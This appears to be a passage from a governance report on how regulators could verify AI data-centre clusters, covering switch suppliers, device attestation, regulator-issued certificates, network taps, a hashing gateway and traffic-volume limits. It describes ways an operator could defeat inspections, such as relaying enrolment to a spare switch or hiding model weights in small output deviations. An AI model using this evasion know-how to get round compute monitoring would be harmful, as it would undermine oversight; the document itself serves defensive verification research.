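Many AI clusters already mix suppliers. *NVIDIA and Celestica Lead Ethernet Switch Sales in AI Clusters* (2026), by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, found that Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of spending on data-centre switches in AI clusters in 2025. It lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI as companies adopting Ethernet, partly because they want a choice of suppliers. Celestica and NVIDIA together had about half of these Ethernet switch sales, and Arista came third.

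NVIDIA's share of all scale-out switches is larger than its Ethernet share because it also dominates InfiniBand. Suppose Ethernet made up two-thirds of sales and InfiniBand the rest. If NVIDIA had a quarter of Ethernet sales and all InfiniBand sales, it would have half of the total, a sixth from Ethernet and a third from InfiniBand. This is only a rough estimate, since Dell'Oro's announcement doesn't separate NVIDIA's share from Celestica's.

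IDC, another research firm, counts Ethernet switches in all data centres, including those that do no AI work. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts NVIDIA's share of revenue at 21.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, just ahead of Arista's 20.7 percent. Figures for the preceding quarters come from IDC's *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026), IDC analysts Butler and Jirovsky (2025), and IDC's *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 42.1% in the Second Quarter of 2025* (2025).

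| Quarter | NVIDIA's Ethernet switch revenue | Share of the data-centre segment |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 25.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.0 billion | 11.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.5 billion | 15.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $2.1 billion | 21.5% |

The top row is odd because IDC said NVIDIA first led this market in the first quarter of 2026, although it had already ranked NVIDIA first, with a higher share, in the second quarter of 2025. IDC may have revised the earlier figure. Its quarterly releases for 2025 imply data-centre totals that add up to about a billion dollars more than the full-year total it published in March 2026, which would fit a downward revision.

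Financial Express reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told shareholders in June 2026 that Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet product line, was "now larger than all other Ethernet networking peers combined". IDC's figures don't support this for switches. Arista's data-centre revenue alone nearly equalled NVIDIA's, and Cisco's was about 1.8 billion dollars. Huang may have been counting more than switches, because Spectrum-X also includes network cards and cables. NVIDIA's latest quarterly results at the time showed 14.8 billion dollars of revenue from all data-centre networking. The switch figures are the relevant ones for judging who could act as a topology witness.

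The ranking was similar in the second quarter of 2026. Celestica led sales of Ethernet switches for AI clusters, followed by NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco, according to Dell'Oro figures in Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Cisco gained the most share, and Dell'Oro Group (2026) put NVIDIA close behind Celestica.

All these figures measure money, so they are an imperfect guide to how many clusters have another company's switches. In *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (2026), Morgan suspects that higher component prices explain a fair part of the recent growth in revenue. Mixed clusters may also become less common. An IDC analyst quoted by Financial Express attributed NVIDIA's gains to selling switches in a package with GPUs. If a buyer takes the whole package, the regulator has no second supplier to consult.

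### How independent the other switches are

The brand on a switch doesn't always identify the company that made the chip inside. Morgan lists Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco among the makers of switch chips. Arista and Celestica both use Broadcom's Tomahawk chips in switches for AI clusters, so a fault in how those chips count packets could affect both brands. Buying leaf switches from one and spine switches from the other would give a regulator two companies' software and signatures, but perhaps only one company's counters. In the beta-factor model, the shared chip raises β. Dell's PowerSwitch SN6000 contains NVIDIA's own Spectrum-6 chip, so a cluster with Dell switches might have no chip maker other than NVIDIA. A regulator should therefore ask who made the chip in each switch, as well as which brand it is.

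Software is shared even more widely. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) describes how large cloud companies often buy "white-box" switches, which come without a brand's own software, and run open-source operating systems such as SONiC on them. SONiC began at Microsoft and runs on switches from many manufacturers, including NVIDIA. A bug in SONiC's LLDP code could therefore produce the same wrong entry on switches from two otherwise unrelated companies. White-box equipment is a substantial part of the market. IDC attributed 19.6 percent of data-centre switch revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to direct sales by contract manufacturers.

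A regulator can check open-source switch software without the manufacturer's cooperation, because anyone can read the code, build it and compare the resulting hash with the one a switch signs. But a large cloud company may run its own modified version, and the programs that control the switch chip are often closed-source and supplied by the chip's maker.

A more serious problem arises if a cloud company compiles its own modified version of the operating system for its switches, because only that company can then supply the correct hashes. The switches might be entirely independent of NVIDIA but still depend on the company under inspection. If the concern is a dishonest operator, a switch that runs only software signed by Arista or Cisco would probably provide better evidence. Inspectable code is more useful to a regulator who is more worried about a secret order to a manufacturer, provided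 that the regulator can confirm the switch is running it.

Nationality also makes these suppliers less independent. Arista, Broadcom and Cisco are American, like NVIDIA. Celestica is Canadian, but its switches with Broadcom chips still depend on an American supplier. IDC lists one large alternative, Huawei, which is under Chinese jurisdiction. Many governments would object to Huawei equipment in their AI clusters.

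If two servers encrypt their data, a leaf switch between them can still measure the speed of each link and count the bytes, so encryption has a limited effect on evidence about topology. But the switch can't examine the contents, which might have helped to show whether the traffic came from a training run.

Encapsulation can conceal more of the topology. The sender wraps each packet inside another with a new outer address, and switches in the middle forward it using only that address. Cisco's 512-GPU cluster uses a common form called VXLAN for ordinary network management. When leaf switches do the wrapping, as in this design, the outer addresses identify leaf switches instead of servers. Encapsulation barely reduces throughput: in a test on 64 GPUs, Cisco measured 389 gigabytes per second with it and 390 without it. A spine switch can still read the original packet unless the operator encrypts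 it. If the operator did, the regulator would have to rely on the leaf switches to learn which servers exchanged data, and on the cards to confirm it.

### Rival networks inside the rack

Several efforts could let companies other than NVIDIA supply more of the network, and some would put another company's switch between the GPUs themselves.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025. The specification adapts Ethernet to AI traffic, mostly in the scale-out network, by changing how network cards send data and recover from congestion. The leaf switch would still have the same kinds of records. A regulator would benefit mainly at the server end of the cable, because the specification makes it easier for a buyer to choose network cards from AMD or Broadcom. The card and the GPU would then have different makers. But if the card came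 from Broadcom, the leaf switch might also contain a Broadcom chip.

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink for the scale-up network. Its backers, including AMD, Google and Microsoft, released the first specification in April 2025. It supports up to 1,024 accelerators in one network. A simpler approach is to carry UALink's messages over Ethernet, which lets switch makers adapt chips they already have. By July 2026, HPE was shipping a Juniper switch that does this, the QFX5252. The market is still very new, and Dell'Oro expected Ethernet switches for scale-up networks to start appearing in significant numbers only in the second half of 2026.

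AMD's Helios, a rack with 72 AMD GPUs, is the closest rival to the NVL72. AMD planned to deliver the first racks in the second half of 2026. HPE announced in December 2025 that it would supply a switch for the scale-up network inside Helios, using a Broadcom chip and UALink over Ethernet. Evidence about the links that carry most of the traffic could then come from a switch that the GPU maker didn't build, which isn't possible in an NVL72 rack. However, the arrangement doesn't require the switches to sign records of their connections, and an operator could still control their software. A regulator also can't choose Helios for a developer that has already bought NVIDIA GPUs.

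NVLink Fusion opens NVIDIA's network to other companies' processors, but the switches still come from NVIDIA. In a rack of another company's accelerators, NVIDIA's switch would provide fairly independent evidence of how they are connected, because its maker and endorser would differ from theirs, though NVIDIA would also be that company's competitor. For a rack of NVIDIA GPUs, the program adds no new source of evidence.

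## Adding a second signer or checker to NVIDIA hardware

A regulator that can't choose the switches in a cluster may still be able to change who certifies them. Data-centre companies have a related problem because they buy devices from many manufacturers, each with its own root certificate. They would find it simpler to check every device against one root of their own. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, through which such companies share hardware designs, describes how a device's owner can issue a second certificate for it. Contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA worked on the draft, but it is unfinished and several parts still contain only a "TODO".

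### Issuing the second certificate

The most complete example of the procedure is for Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that companies can build into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* gives the steps in order. Devices use the SPDM protocol to return certificates and signed measurements, and each numbered slot holds one certificate chain.

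1. The owner checks the device in the usual way, using the manufacturer's chain in slot 0, which nobody can overwrite.
2. If necessary, the owner asks which keys the device has and which slots are free.
3. The owner sends a nonce and asks the device to submit one of its keys for certification.
4. The device returns the public key and the nonce inside a signed envelope. The manufacturer's chain already covers the key that signs the envelope.
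5. The owner checks the envelope and issues a certificate for the submitted key.
6. The owner writes the new certificate into slot 2 and reads it back to confirm that the device stored it.
7. Verifiers afterwards ask for slot 2 and check the device's evidence against the owner's root.

The envelope links the key being certified to a device that the manufacturer has vouched for. An ordinary certificate request lacks this link because the device signs it only with the key it wants certified. That signature proves that the sender controls the key, but the sender could be a laptop. Some devices can't sign a request with certain long-lived keys, so the draft lets them fill the signature field with zeros and rely on the envelope alone. The owner then depends on the device's firmware to submit the right key, and an attacker who had found a flaw in that firmware might get their own key certified.

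The owner must also control who can write to the slots. CHIPS Alliance lists several attacks on an unprotected slot, including installing a malicious certificate and rewriting the memory until it wears out. Caliptra therefore has separate credentials for the manufacturer, the owner and a tenant (a customer who rents the machine). In an inspected cluster, the operator would probably hold the owner's credential. A regulator could use the tenant's slot, because a device can have several certificate issuers at once.

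### When someone steals the manufacturer's key

The main security argument for a second certificate is that it protects against a compromised manufacturer. Suppose a regulator certifies every device in a cluster, and a thief later steals the key that NVIDIA uses to certify its switches. The thief can then make a program on an ordinary server pass for an NVIDIA switch. A verifier that trusts NVIDIA's root will accept the program, but one that trusts only the regulator's root will reject it, because the regulator never certified the program's key. The Open Compute Project points out that verifiers can also keep accepting evidence from the devices that were in place before the theft.

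This protection works only if the manufacturer's certificates are sound on the day of enrolment, which the Open Compute Project calls "point-in-time" trust. If the theft happened in February, the impostor could enrol in March with a valid NVIDIA certificate, and the regulator would give it a second certificate.

Even after NVIDIA discovered the theft and revoked the impostor's certificate, the second certificate, issued by the regulator, would remain valid until the regulator withdrew it. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, which describes another open root of trust, expects an owner to keep a register that matches each manufacturer's certificate to the owner's certificate for the same device, so that the owner can act on the manufacturer's revocations. With such a register, the regulator would have to re-examine only the devices it enrolled while the thief had the key. The Open Compute Project's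 draft excludes revocation from its scope, so a regulator would need to design this part itself.

An owner can also do without the manufacturer's certificates. Fedorkow and colleagues say that owners who don't want to trust the manufacturer's keys can inspect devices physically and program them in a secure location. This establishes which box holds a key, but it is much weaker evidence that the chip inside is genuine, unless the inspector also knows where the chip has been since it left the factory.

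### Choosing which key to certify

A device may have several keys, and the regulator's choice among them affects what its certificate proves. Caliptra derives its most basic key from a secret already in the chip when it ships. Someone in the supply chain who extracted that secret could clone the device. Caliptra therefore derives another key from the secret and *field entropy*, a random value that the owner can program into the chip on arrival, so copying the original secret is not enough to reproduce this key. In an inspection, the regulator should supply the random value, since an operator who knew both the secret and the random value could still make a clone.

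Other keys also depend on the firmware. If a regulator certifies one of these keys and the firmware it depends on later changes, the device derives a different key and the certificate no longer matches. The Open Compute Project calls this *deactivation*. It could expose altered firmware even if NVIDIA had signed the alteration and published a matching reference value, for instance under a secret government order. However, every legitimate update to that firmware also requires a new enrolment, which again depends on NVIDIA's certificates.

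Deactivation is also reversible. An operator could load different firmware after an inspection and restore the original before the next one, and the certificate would work again, so the regulator would have to check at unpredictable times or require a record of every restart.

### Which NVIDIA devices accept another certificate

NVIDIA's network cards offer the most room for a second signer. The ConnectX-9, like the older cards, accepts customers' certificate chains in its spare slots, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. The external roots of trust in a GB200 switch tray accept only NVIDIA's certificates, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026, manual version 5.0).

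Version 6.0 of the manual still allows customer chains on BlueField-3, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. It is unconfirmed whether version 6.0 keeps the restriction on external roots of trust, so a regulator should ask NVIDIA before making plans that depend on the answer.

| Signer | Can a customer add a certificate? |
|---|---|
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards | Yes, in spare slots |
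| BlueField-3 DPU | Yes, in spare slots |
| External root of trust in a GB200 switch tray | No, according to version 5.0 of the manual |
| TPM in an NVLink switch | Yes, since software release 25.02.4253 |
| TPM in an InfiniBand switch | Yes, since software release 25.02.4282 |

The entry for NVLink switches comes from NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, which documents commands to import, display and delete an owner's certificate for the TPM's attestation key. NVIDIA's InfiniBand manual lists the same commands, also under the title *TPM Commands*. The commands resemble a design from OpenConfig, a group of network operators. In that design, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the owner's certificate covers the same underlying key as the manufacturer's and lets the owner run later checks without relying on the manufacturer's certificate authority. Arista's switches also support the OpenConfig services (Mahabaleshwar,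 2026), so a regulator could issue certificates under one root for both NVIDIA and Arista switches.

In a GB200 switch tray, a regulator could therefore add its certificate to the TPM's evidence about startup, but not to the more useful evidence about the firmware that runs the NVLink ports.

However, a certificate is only a signed statement about a public key, and the device doesn't have to store it. A regulator could record the lasting public key of each external root of trust at installation, then accept signatures only from that key or keys certified by it. If someone later stole NVIDIA's certificate authority key, this private list would give the same protection as a customer slot. The list would also still work if an operator used the delete command on a TPM. It would be less convenient, because the regulator would have to distribute it to every verifier, and the regulator would have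 no say in how the device derives its keys.

A regulator can't yet assume that the sequence for Caliptra will work with the slots on a ConnectX-9. CHIPS Alliance says that the draft's enrolment features need SPDM version 1.3 or later, but NVIDIA describes its devices as using version 1.1. NVIDIA's certificate pages for the ConnectX cards also don't explain how a customer installs a certificate chain, which key it covers or who may replace it.

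### Outside verifiers, public logs and open designs

A second certificate changes the endorser, at least after enrolment. Other proposals would change the checking, the reference values or the design of the root of trust.

Intel Trust Authority is an example of an outside verifier. For a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, Intel by default checks only the processor's evidence and includes NVIDIA's signed result for the GPUs in its own signed result. The final result has signatures from two companies, although only NVIDIA has checked the GPUs. In a Vera Rubin rack, where NVIDIA also makes the CPU, Intel would have no processor of its own to check.

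Intel's local verifier takes over the GPU check but still needs NVIDIA's files, and any outside verifier would find it difficult to work without them. For the external roots of trust, NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* warns verifiers not to assume the number or format of the measurements a device will return, because firmware updates can change both. The files that accompany each release are the authoritative description.

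A public transparency log would make those files harder to change secretly. In principle, NVIDIA's manifest service could give one regulator a different manifest from everyone else. The publisher can add entries to a transparency log but can't remove any without being detected. The log's operator signs a single hash computed from all the entries. A verifier can confirm that a manifest is in the log using a short proof, about 20 hashes for a million entries. Chrome already requires this kind of logging for most website certificates.

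The log works only if verifiers reject any manifest that isn't on it and observers compare the signed summaries they receive, since the operator could otherwise show each of them a different list. A government that ordered NVIDIA to approve altered firmware would then also have to make NVIDIA publish the new hash, and a regulator could notice an unannounced release and ask about it. But a hash doesn't reveal what the firmware does, so if an insider altered an ordinary release, its log entry would look like any other. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insider attacks on source code and build systems are particularly hard to spot. It is unclear whether NVIDIA submits its manifests to such a log.

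Open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan let outsiders look for faults in the component that holds the keys, but they don't determine who certifies those keys. Caliptra's slot 0 belongs to the company that makes the chip, which could also build something different from the published design. The OpenPRoT project, which develops open firmware for roots of trust, acknowledges that its security depends heavily on the underlying hardware, and leaves it to hardware vendors to document how they protect their keys. It is also unclear which chips in a Vera Rubin rack, if any, contain Caliptra.

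The table uses the attestation roles introduced earlier to show how much each addition takes away from NVIDIA.

| Addition | What leaves NVIDIA's hands | What stays with NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own certificates | Endorser, after enrolment | Endorser on the day of enrolment, and reference value provider |
| Intel's service in its default mode | Nothing for the GPUs | Verifier, endorser and reference value provider for the GPUs |
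| Intel's local verifier | Verifier | Endorser and reference value provider |
| Public log of reference values | No role, but NVIDIA can't publish a value secretly | Endorser and reference value provider |
| Open root of trust | No role, but outsiders can examine the design | Endorser and reference value provider |

None of these additions gives another party a veto over firmware. An Open Compute Project draft on transferring device ownership, by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, comes closer because it adds a second signature from the owner. If a device ran only firmware that both NVIDIA and a regulator had signed, NVIDIA couldn't replace the firmware alone. The regulator would have to review each update quickly, since a delay could leave a known security flaw in place across the cluster.

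### A regulator that enrols every device

A regulator with the necessary authority could enrol every GPU, NVLink switch chip and ConnectX-9 card in the eight-rack cluster, which has 252 of these devices per rack and 2,016 in total. The regulator would check each device against NVIDIA's root, record its key and location, and issue a certificate or add the key to its private list. Later inspectors would accept only keys that the regulator had enrolled.

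The operator's best opportunity to cheat may be on the first day, when it could relay the enrolment request for an altered switch to an unmodified one in a storeroom. The regulator would then record the storeroom switch's key as belonging to the rack, and that switch could answer every later request. To prevent this, an inspector needs to confirm that the request reached the device in front of them, for example by connecting to it directly with its other cables unplugged.

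Enrolling every device in a large cluster takes time. A site with 40,000 GPUs in full NVL72 racks would have about 140,000 devices to enrol. At one minute each, one inspector would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks. A regulator might instead enrol the devices at the factory that assembles the racks, and seal the racks before they leave.

If the first day goes well, relaying becomes harder, because a spare switch has a key that the regulator hasn't enrolled, and an enrolled switch from elsewhere in the cluster has the wrong key for the location being checked. But the operator has physical access to the devices for years. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell it from a real one. Enrolling the TPM wouldn't prevent this, so the regulator would still need seals or repeat visits.

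| Shared cause of error | Effect of enrolling every device |
|---|---|
| Theft of NVIDIA's certificate authority key | Removed for devices enrolled before the theft |
| Flaw in firmware or hardware | None |
| Wrong reference value | None, unless the regulator also sets its own values |
| Commercial interest | Little, because NVIDIA still decides what its devices measure |
| Legal compulsion | Partly removed, since an order to certify impostors comes too late but an order to alter firmware doesn't |
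| Unclear definition of a connection | None |
| Operator interference | Partly removed, because swapping or relaying devices becomes harder |

Enrolment also makes the regulator's signing key a target, because anyone who stole it could certify impostors for the whole cluster. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring each device to have both its own certificate and NVIDIA's, so that a thief would have to steal signing keys from both organizations. But if both certificates cover the same key inside the device, extracting that key would defeat them both.

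None of these certificates can reveal a fault in the silicon. Suppose the circuits in an NVLink switch chip were designed so that, under a particular setting, one port was reported as empty while it carried traffic. Every chip made to that design would have the fault, but each would also have a genuine key and approved firmware. Its measurements would match NVIDIA's reference values, because they record firmware and settings but not circuits. The regulator's certificate would correctly confirm that the chip was the one originally installed, but the fault would have been there since before installation.

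Comparing chips wouldn't expose a fault they all share, since all 36 switch chips in a rack would produce the same false report. An inspector could plug and unplug known cables and see whether the reports changed, which would expose a port that was always reported as empty. The test would miss a fault triggered by a setting that was off during the inspection, and the regulator would then certify every replacement chip with the same fault.

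## Checking a cluster with network taps and timing measurements

A design fault shared by every NVLink switch chip could hide a port from the chips' own reports, but data leaving that port would still have to travel along a cable. A regulator could look for that data with a network tap, a device that copies traffic from a cable for recording or inspection. NVIDIA would not have to make the tap or vouch for it. Researchers have also tested measuring how much data passes between servers and how quickly a GPU reads its own memory, neither of which requires an NVIDIA certificate.

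### Why the two sides need not trust the same chip

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working paper written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It considers the hardest case for a regulator, in which rival states have agreed on limits to AI but expect each other to cheat in secret. One side operates the cluster, the other inspects it, and each distrusts the other's hardware.

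Cankaya recommends that researchers give a low priority to one obvious answer, a chip that both sides have examined and trust. A saboteur in the factory can alter a chip by changing the trace impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

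He proposes instead that each side trust only its own processors and check what the other side's processors send. For example, the regulator could install a tap that hashes the cluster's traffic and sends out the hashes. The tap handles the operator's secrets, and the operator has no reason to trust it. But a splitter on the tap's output fibre can give the operator an exact copy of everything the tap sends. Because the operator has the original traffic, it can compute the same hashes and compare them. If the tap sent part of a model's parameters instead, the operator would find out without knowing anything about the chip inside the tap.

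Both sides still have to inspect the optical parts that control where the data goes. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. It has no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Cankaya wants any parts that a thorough inspection would destroy to be easy to swap, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

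Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". A second certificate on an NVIDIA switch doesn't solve that problem, whereas a tap produces evidence without relying on the switch. The computers that later examine the data could still share errors, so they must come from separate supply chains and have little code in common.

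The design also depends heavily on guards and sensors to monitor continuously who enters the data centre, how the taps are cabled, what crosses the outer perimeter, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sound. Cankaya published the paper as a draft to attract corrections and says its account of possible attacks is underdeveloped.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

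*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes in more detail how to capture the evidence. It proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Engineers call traffic on these links north-south, and traffic between machines inside the data centre east-west. The gateway would usually sit just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet, so that it handles readable data.

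1. The regulator and the operator each supply a random-number device. Both devices commit to a value before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two values, so neither side can choose the result.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to carry a hidden message. Where it needs random values, it uses the jointly produced ones.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
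4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets, and sends the regulator only the hash.
5. Both sides note when the hash arrives, and the operator stores the original data.

Each side can check the other's equipment at several points. Splitters let both sides confirm that the gateway used the agreed random values. The operator runs a device that re-times the hashes on their way out, in case their timing carries a hidden signal from the regulator's processor. A splitter after that device lets the regulator confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

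The regulator can challenge any stored hash later. The operator looks up which prompts and responses the hash covers and sends them to a secure facility, where computers rebuild the packets and hash them again. A match shows that the operator supplied the data that crossed the boundary. The facility can then rerun the declared model on the same prompts and check whether it gives the same responses. The facility reports the outcome to the regulator without showing it the data.

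Random sampling keeps this manageable. If a fraction p of the records are false and the regulator challenges k of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 challenges give a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, however large the cluster is. This calculation applies only to traffic that crossed a tap. If an operator moved data over an untapped cable, there would be no record of it to sample.

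Each hash also needs to cover enough text to protect the operator. If it covered only a single token (the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step), the regulator could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest covering more text with each hash, for instance 100 packets.

### Costs and gaps in the gateway design

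The operator's main expense is storing the original data. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, and about 200 bytes of traffic per token, most of it packaging:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second, or about 1,260 petabytes per year

This would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At 500 euros each, they would cost about 22.5 million euros, which the paper puts at under 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The volume is a deliberately high estimate, and compression and better packaging could reduce it by several orders of magnitude. However, the storage cost is understated because it covers only one copy on bare drives, with no servers, electricity or spares. The regulator would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes, which would add roughly 3.6 million euros at the same price per drive.

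These figures assume a data centre that mainly serves a language model to customers. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Others would have to handle physical monitoring and the search for undeclared data centres.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They point to existing equipment that performs the separate tasks at full speed, such as the taps stock exchanges use to record trades. But they acknowledge that the combination still needs testing, including by specialists who try to defeat it.

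The largest remaining leak is in the model's responses. Because of rounding differences, a rerun may not reproduce a response exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Methods that make a model's output exactly repeatable would eliminate most of this leak, and the paper cites recent progress on them.

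The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but even a perfect gateway would not directly stop the computation. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on internal links for later work.

### Which links a tap can fit

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) compares the places where a regulator might put taps. A passive tap is an optical splitter that diverts perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the light in a fibre to a recorder. It adds no noticeable delay and can't change the data. An active tap receives the whole signal and sends it on again. It can clean headers and timing as the gateway does, but it adds delay, and the link goes down if the tap fails.

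Active taps suit the boundary, where there is little traffic. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 Hopper GPUs serving a language model needs less than one gigabit per second to the outside world. The same group might have about 205,000 gigabits per second of capacity for exchanging data with other groups during training. Any added delay on those links slows the GPUs, so he favours passive taps there.

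Whether a passive tap works depends on how much light the link can spare. Engineers measure the loss in decibels. If a splitter leaves a fraction f of the light on the main fibre, the loss is

−10 × log₁₀(f)

A splitter weakens the signal by 0.46 decibels when it diverts 10 percent of the light and by 0.22 when it diverts 5 percent. Imperfections and joins can add as much as about 0.3 decibels. Single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and serves longer links, generally has enough margin for either tap. Multimode fibre, a cheaper kind for short links, can tolerate only the 5 percent tap, and only if the cable runs directly between devices without patch panels. Margins also vary from link to link. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres and concludes that half a decibel of extra loss would measurably increase failures across a large network.

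Copper is much harder to tap. The NVLink connections inside an NVL72 rack are copper, and nobody can split an electrical signal at these speeds the way a splitter divides light. A tap would need electronics that reconstruct the signal after a loss of up to 45 decibels, a factor of about 30,000. One option is to change the NVLink switch chip so that it copies some of its traffic to a monitoring port. Only NVIDIA could do that, so the regulator would again depend on NVIDIA's chip for the evidence. Another option is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends a signal. Each retimer adds a delay of about 60 nanoseconds or more, and its maker would have to add an output for the copied data. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

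| Where the tap goes | Suitable tap | What it could record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the data centre | Active | Prompts, responses and other traffic in and out | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Passive | Models and data loaded, and copies saved during training | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between GPU servers or racks | Passive, with random sampling | Data that GPUs exchange across those links | 0.2% to 1.5% |
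| Copper NVLink inside a rack | None without a chip maker's help | Data that GPUs exchange within the rack | Not estimated |

The costs come from Cankaya's research note. They cover materials but not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the taps.

Recording all traffic between GPUs would take too much storage, so Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. The operator couldn't predict which link would be next. Covering the world's AI chips would take about 390,000 of these switches, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023, so he expects any worldwide scheme to begin at data-centre boundaries.

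Encryption could also limit how useful taps are. A tap on an encrypted link can still measure the traffic, and an operator who holds the keys can decrypt the stored data for a later challenge. But some confidential-computing hardware is designed to keep the keys even from the operator, and NVIDIA is extending encryption across its racks. Because of how NVIDIA's chips handle keys, a regulator could have a complete set of hashes from an independent tap but no way to examine the data they were computed from.

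### What a boundary tap leaves open

A tap at the edge of a data centre records only the traffic entering and leaving, so it could produce the same hashes whether the building held one cluster of 100,000 GPUs or ten clusters of 10,000, as long as the prompts and responses were the same. It can help show what the GPUs were used for, but it can't confirm a map of how they are connected.

Tighter boundaries give better evidence of topology. Cankaya's system overview suggests drawing them around groups of a few hundred accelerators for serving models to users. Taps on every link between such groups would show which ones exchanged data and how much. If the regulator drew a boundary around the eight racks in the earlier example, training traffic on a tapped cable across it would contradict the declaration that no cable joins them to any others. The operator couldn't prevent this with a stolen NVIDIA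 key or a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware, because the evidence doesn't depend on NVIDIA's keys or firmware.

This inference has limits. A tap identifies the cable it is on but not necessarily the device at the far end. A cable that carries no data during monitoring leaves no trace in the traffic. Taps also give no evidence about untapped cables, so an inspector would have to search for them. The regulator would therefore shift some of its reliance from NVIDIA to its own inspectors.

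A tap generally records traffic on its own level of the network and any traffic passing to higher levels, but misses whatever stays below. Boundaries around small groups don't suit training, because the groups have to exchange so much data. The regulator would have to either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, which would hide its internal layout, or tap the fast links inside. As copper networks grow, less of the traffic reaches links that can take a passive tap. Cankaya thinks a single rack of NVIDIA's planned NVL576 design could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026.

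A tap's independence also depends on its components. Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, partly because a saboteur in the factory can't know what the circuit will be. They also mention network cards as a possible basis for the gateway. If a regulator built its taps around NVIDIA's ConnectX cards, the taps would lose much of the independence they were meant to provide.

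### Measuring only the amount of traffic

A regulator that can't examine the contents of traffic can still measure its volume. The interconnect caps described earlier are based on this idea. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested it on a small cluster, under the supervision of MIRI's technical governance team.

The test relies on training a model requiring far more network traffic than using it. Copies of a model must repeatedly share gradients during training but can work separately when answering users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each training step produces about 1.34 terabytes of gradients, which a server must both send and receive. If a step takes ten seconds, traffic in both directions averages about 270 gigabytes per second in total. A 72-GPU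 system answering users at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, if each token takes two bytes.

The researchers' cluster had two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, joined by one 100-gigabit Ethernet link. The researchers trained two small language models across the servers, then used other models to generate text, images and video. A monitoring program on each server recorded the traffic.

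| Workload | Typical traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second |

Video generation also stayed below one megabyte per second, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose. At that limit, the training runs could not have finished in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the GPUs briefly exceeded the limit, so a real rule would need an exception for loading. They also tried a form of training designed to send far less data than ordinary training. It did, but still sent enough for the monitor to flag it. They warn that methods that send even less data may appear, and that they didn't test some existing kinds of training that may need less communication.

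The right limit for a large cluster is less clear. The estimate of 1.4 megabytes per second for 72 GPUs is above the limit used in the test. It also assumes two bytes per token, while Cankaya's research note allows 250 bytes for the packaging around each token sent to a user. With that packaging, the same 72 GPUs would send about 180 megabytes per second. Training would still need about 1,500 times that rate, so a workable limit is possible. But a regulator would have to set it for a particular system and might have to specify how operators package their data.

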